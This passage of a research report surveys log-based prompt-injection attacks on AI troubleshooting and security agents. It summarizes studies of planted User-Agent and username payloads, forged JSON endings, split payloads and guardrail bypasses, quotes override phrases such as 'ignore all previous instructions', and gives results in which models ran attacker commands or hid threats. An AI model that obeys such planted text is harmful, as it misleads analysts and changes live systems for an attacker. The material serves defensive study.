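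The researchers ran five trials of each combination of three demonstration applications, two agent designs, two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs. The agent proposed the attacker's repair in 90% of the 180 trials. The rate was lowest, at 82%, for a hotel booking application where the payload could reach the agent only inside web addresses, which garbled it. Another AI model judged whether each attack had succeeded. The researchers checked 20 of its judgments by hand and found no mistakes.

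The researchers tried ten cruder, standard prompt injections, such as telling the model to ignore all previous instructions, on the setup they considered easiest to attack. None worked, and in about half the runs the agent identified the text as malicious.

They also built a defense, AIOpsShield, that removes outsiders' text before the agent reads it. During setup, the defender sends a harmless marker through every input the tool can find and notes where it turns up in the telemetry. From then on, AIOpsShield replaces whatever appears in those places with a label. In simplified form:

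```
before:  login failed, user: [attacker's text], browser: [attacker's text]
after:   login failed, user: User#12, browser: UserAgent#16
```

The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still detect that one browser caused hundreds of errors. When the researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, all of them failed. AIOpsShield made little difference when there was no attack. On 36 such test runs, the agent succeeded 18 times without it and 17 times with it.

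This defense would probably have stopped Matan's payload, because a label would have replaced the entire User-Agent value, including the brackets. It can miss a field left out of the setup or a log message with no regular structure. It may also be less suitable for security work than for troubleshooting. The 36 runs involved problems such as a wrong port setting, where an outsider's text is rarely useful, but someone investigating a break-in may need to know exactly what the attacker sent.

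### False addresses in log summaries

In LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* (September 2025), security consultant Tom Neaves described tests on simple chatbots that summarize logs. He put instructions in the User-Agent header of a web request and in the username of a failed remote login. In both cases he told the model to report a different source address without mentioning the change, and the summary gave the false address.

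Neaves withheld a third example, which concerned Windows, until LevelBlue's *Scenario 3* in January 2026. Documentation he consulted limited usernames to 20 characters, but Windows logged 120 characters in the username field of a failed login and another 120 in the domain field. The two fields had enough room for a payload that made the login attempt appear to come from a payroll computer. An analyst might then investigate the wrong machine while the attack continued elsewhere. Microsoft decided the long fields did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing.

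These are single examples on models that Neaves did not name, so they don't show how often the attack works. But they confirm that planted text can falsify a summary, and Google's link fix would not prevent that.

### Eight models and 32 payloads

Shah's April 2026 study was the broadest comparison of models. It used LogJack, a set of 32 attack payloads and 10 harmless controls stored in Amazon's cloud. Many payloads imitated routine repair instructions and cited invented company procedures. Each model acted as a debugging assistant with tools for reading logs and running commands. The test software intercepted the commands, so none took effect.

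Shah ran every payload five times per model, giving 160 trials under each set of instructions. One set allowed the model to investigate and fix problems, while another told it to report its findings and not fix anything.

| Model | Ran the planted command, allowed to act | Ran any dangerous command, allowed to act | Ran the planted command, told only to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% |
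| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The first and third columns count only trials in which the model's first dangerous command matched the planted one exactly. The middle column is harder to interpret, because some models also ran dangerous commands after reading harmless logs. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 18% of control trials, slightly more often than under attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did so in control trials, which suggests that the planted text probably influenced it, even though it never copied the attacker's command.

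In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a payload as suspicious and removed the address for sending out data, but still ran the rest of the command, which would have changed a setting on a live system.

Shah counted the commands that models ran but did not count false statements, so a model that ran nothing and told the engineer to run the attacker's command would have counted as resisting the attack. This limits how encouraging the low figures in the last column are for assistants that only explain logs.

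### Guardrails missed most of the payloads

Shah also ran the 32 payloads through commercial guardrails. Google's Model Armor detected none of them. Microsoft's Prompt Shield caught one, which contained the words "SYSTEM OVERRIDE", and an open-source filter also caught one. The logs reached the model as the results of tool calls, which Amazon's guardrail did not inspect.

All the guardrails detected the same payloads when Shah submitted them without the surrounding log text. According to Shah, these filters learn to recognize blunt commands, and timestamps, error codes and service names make a planted command look like routine operations.

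Pasquini and colleagues had already seen a similar result when Microsoft's filter and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed all of the team's payloads, while DataSentinel, a research system, caught 15%. None of the three raised a false alarm on clean telemetry.

The Model Armor result is relevant to Cloud Assist because its MCP users can turn on that filter. Shah reported the bypass to Google's bounty program, which replied that "safety guardrail bypasses in our AI products are not in scope". Google had paid Matan for a product flaw, but it did not treat the filter bypass as one.

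### Forged endings

Matan's payload began with punctuation that made the log entry appear to end, and two later experiments used the same idea.

In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a 2026 talk at the Black Hat Asia conference, Nakajima attacked an AI agent that investigates break-ins. In the scenario, the attacker already controlled a Windows computer and hid a payload in the settings of a scheduled task, where the agent would look for signs of intrusion. Closing brackets in the payload made the tool's JSON output seem to end early. In the text after them, the attacker posed as a security administrator and told the agent to report that it had found no threat.

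Nakajima tried this 50 times with each of four models and four ways of asking for the investigation. When the analyst required an answer in an exact format with fixed fields, the attack never worked on three of the models and worked 12% of the time on the fourth. The three looser requests were much riskier. Qwen3-235B hid the threat in at least 98% of trials with each of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 10%, 34% and 0%.

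In May 2026, Pandey and Bhujang compared forged endings with other kinds of payload. They generated artificial security logs, added payloads to 120 malicious entries for each test, and had GPT-4o mini, a small and by then old model, summarize them. Some payloads contained a fake closing tag followed by a verdict that the event was harmless. The researchers counted a payload as successful if the summary accepted the planted instruction, left out the attack or wrongly concluded that the event was harmless.

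| Payload | Success in summaries with no defense |
|---|---|
| Forged ending or other fake structure | 96% |
| False claim of authority | 49% |
| Direct order to ignore instructions | 7% |
| Text made to look encoded | 0% |

This helps show how much Matan's attack depended on the punctuation, which Tenable left open. Fake structure made a large difference on this model, although the payloads also differed in wording.

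Summarizing was the most vulnerable of the three tasks tested. The same fake structure succeeded in 17% of cases when the model only had to label an event as harmless or malicious, and in 39% when it had to recommend a response. The model selects what goes into a summary, so a summary can mislead by omission. Almost none of the misleading summaries explicitly labelled the event harmless, so a monitor that searched for that label would have missed nearly all of them.

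Defenses helped, but none solved the problem. Wrapping each field in tags and telling the model not to trust the contents, much as Google advises developers, reduced the success rate of fake structure in summaries from 96% to 75%. The fake tag printed in the paper didn't match the tags used in the defense, so an attacker may not need to guess the right one. Restricting the output to fixed templates lowered the rate to 38%, and removing suspicious phrases from the input lowered it to 27%.

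These percentages come from one model and artificial logs. Nakajima's fixed format worked better than the templates did here, possibly because the models, tasks and formats differed.

### Batch size and split payloads

The number of log entries a model reads at once can also affect the attack. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* describes an undated experiment in which five small open models summarized web logs over 2,250 runs. A payload in the User-Agent field was meant to make the summary direct analysts to the attacker's email address.

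The attack succeeded in 16.1% of runs overall. A single planted entry succeeded in 60.4% of runs when it was one of ten entries, but never when it was one of 50 or 100. In the 50-entry test, the model received the planted entry every time but never followed it. In the 100-entry test, the search step never passed it to the model, so that result doesn't measure the model's resistance.

If larger models behave similarly, the "Explain this log entry" button favors an attacker, because the planted entry is the only one in the prompt. An analyst who narrows a search to a few suspicious entries creates nearly the same situation.

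When a model reads many log entries, an attacker can split a payload across them. Karanjai and colleagues did this in July 2026, so that a filter checking one entry at a time would find only fragments. The split payloads worked in 76.4% of cases, while their ordinary payloads worked 83.4% of the time on average across three commercial models.

Combining input filtering, stronger instructions to the model and checks on its output reduced successful attacks by 90.4%. The remaining success rate of 8.4% could still be enough for an attacker who distributes payloads widely.

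### Limited permissions and human approval

Because filters miss some payloads, several of these researchers recommend limiting what a model can do if an injection succeeds. For example, an agent that can only read logs and describe resources can't change a firewall. Shah suggests approving read requests automatically, asking a person before any change, and blocking the riskiest commands.

In Nakajima's demonstrations, an investigating agent with administrator rights ran a program that gave the attacker control of a computer. The more restricted investigator role would have prevented this, according to Nakajima, but it would not have stopped the agent from hiding a threat or blaming a harmless program.

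Human approval has a similar weakness, because the reviewer often relies on the model's account of the problem. Pasquini and colleagues designed their payloads to recommend repairs that an engineer might accept. Neither they nor Shah nor Nakajima measured how often a human reviewer would have rejected the attacker's proposal.

### The search for real attacks

In August 2026, the security startup Tenet demonstrated "Ghostjacking", an attack in which text planted in logs or alerts led AI agents to make harmful changes using access they already had, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*. Tenet sells protection against rogue agents. All the reported attacks were controlled laboratory tests, according to PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026).

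Nakajima's slides cite two cases that might seem to involve real attackers. One, reported by the security company Sygnia, was probably a test, in which planted comments made an AI summary ignore signs of a password-stealing tool. The quoted text is presented as a "red team reality check", and a red team is a group hired to imitate attackers.

The other case is closer to a real attack. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes malware with an instruction in its code, rather than in a log, that was meant to make an AI analyst declare the malware harmless. The instruction failed against the models Check Point tried, and the malware looked like an unfinished prototype.

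In *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster presented at DEF CON in August 2026, Seymour goes beyond artificial logs by testing which planted fields survive a real company's log-processing system and reach its AI agents. The abstract gives no figures and mentions no actual attack.

None of these publications documents an outsider using planted log text against a real victim. Such attacks may have happened unnoticed, since a successful payload can make the summary look normal, although the payload would usually remain in the logs.

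### What Gemini Cloud Assist can read and change now

Cloud Assist has gained much more access since Matan tested it. According to Google Cloud's documentation from August 2026, it can read logs, measurements, configurations and, for some services, the customer's application code. It can make a series of lookups, choosing each one based on what it has already found, and it keeps a memory of past sessions. If that memory retained something from a planted log entry, it could affect later answers, but none of the experiments above tested this.

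Cloud Assist can change resources only with the user's consent. LogJack's models needed no consent when Shah allowed them to act, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 53.8% is a poor estimate of how often Cloud Assist would change resources for an attacker.

According to Google Cloud, background investigations run under a separate account instead of the user's, and Google records what that account does. The investigations don't change the customer's systems, but planted text could lead them to wrong conclusions that an engineer might act on.

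According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Cloud Assist*, the assistant now runs on Gemini 3. The Gemini models that Shah and Nakajima tested were all from the older 2.5 series. The newest models named in any of the experiments with published figures were Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In LogJack, those two resisted planted commands far better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, so newer models may be safer. Without a test of Gemini 3 inside Cloud Assist, it is unclear how much of that improvement applies to Google's assistant.
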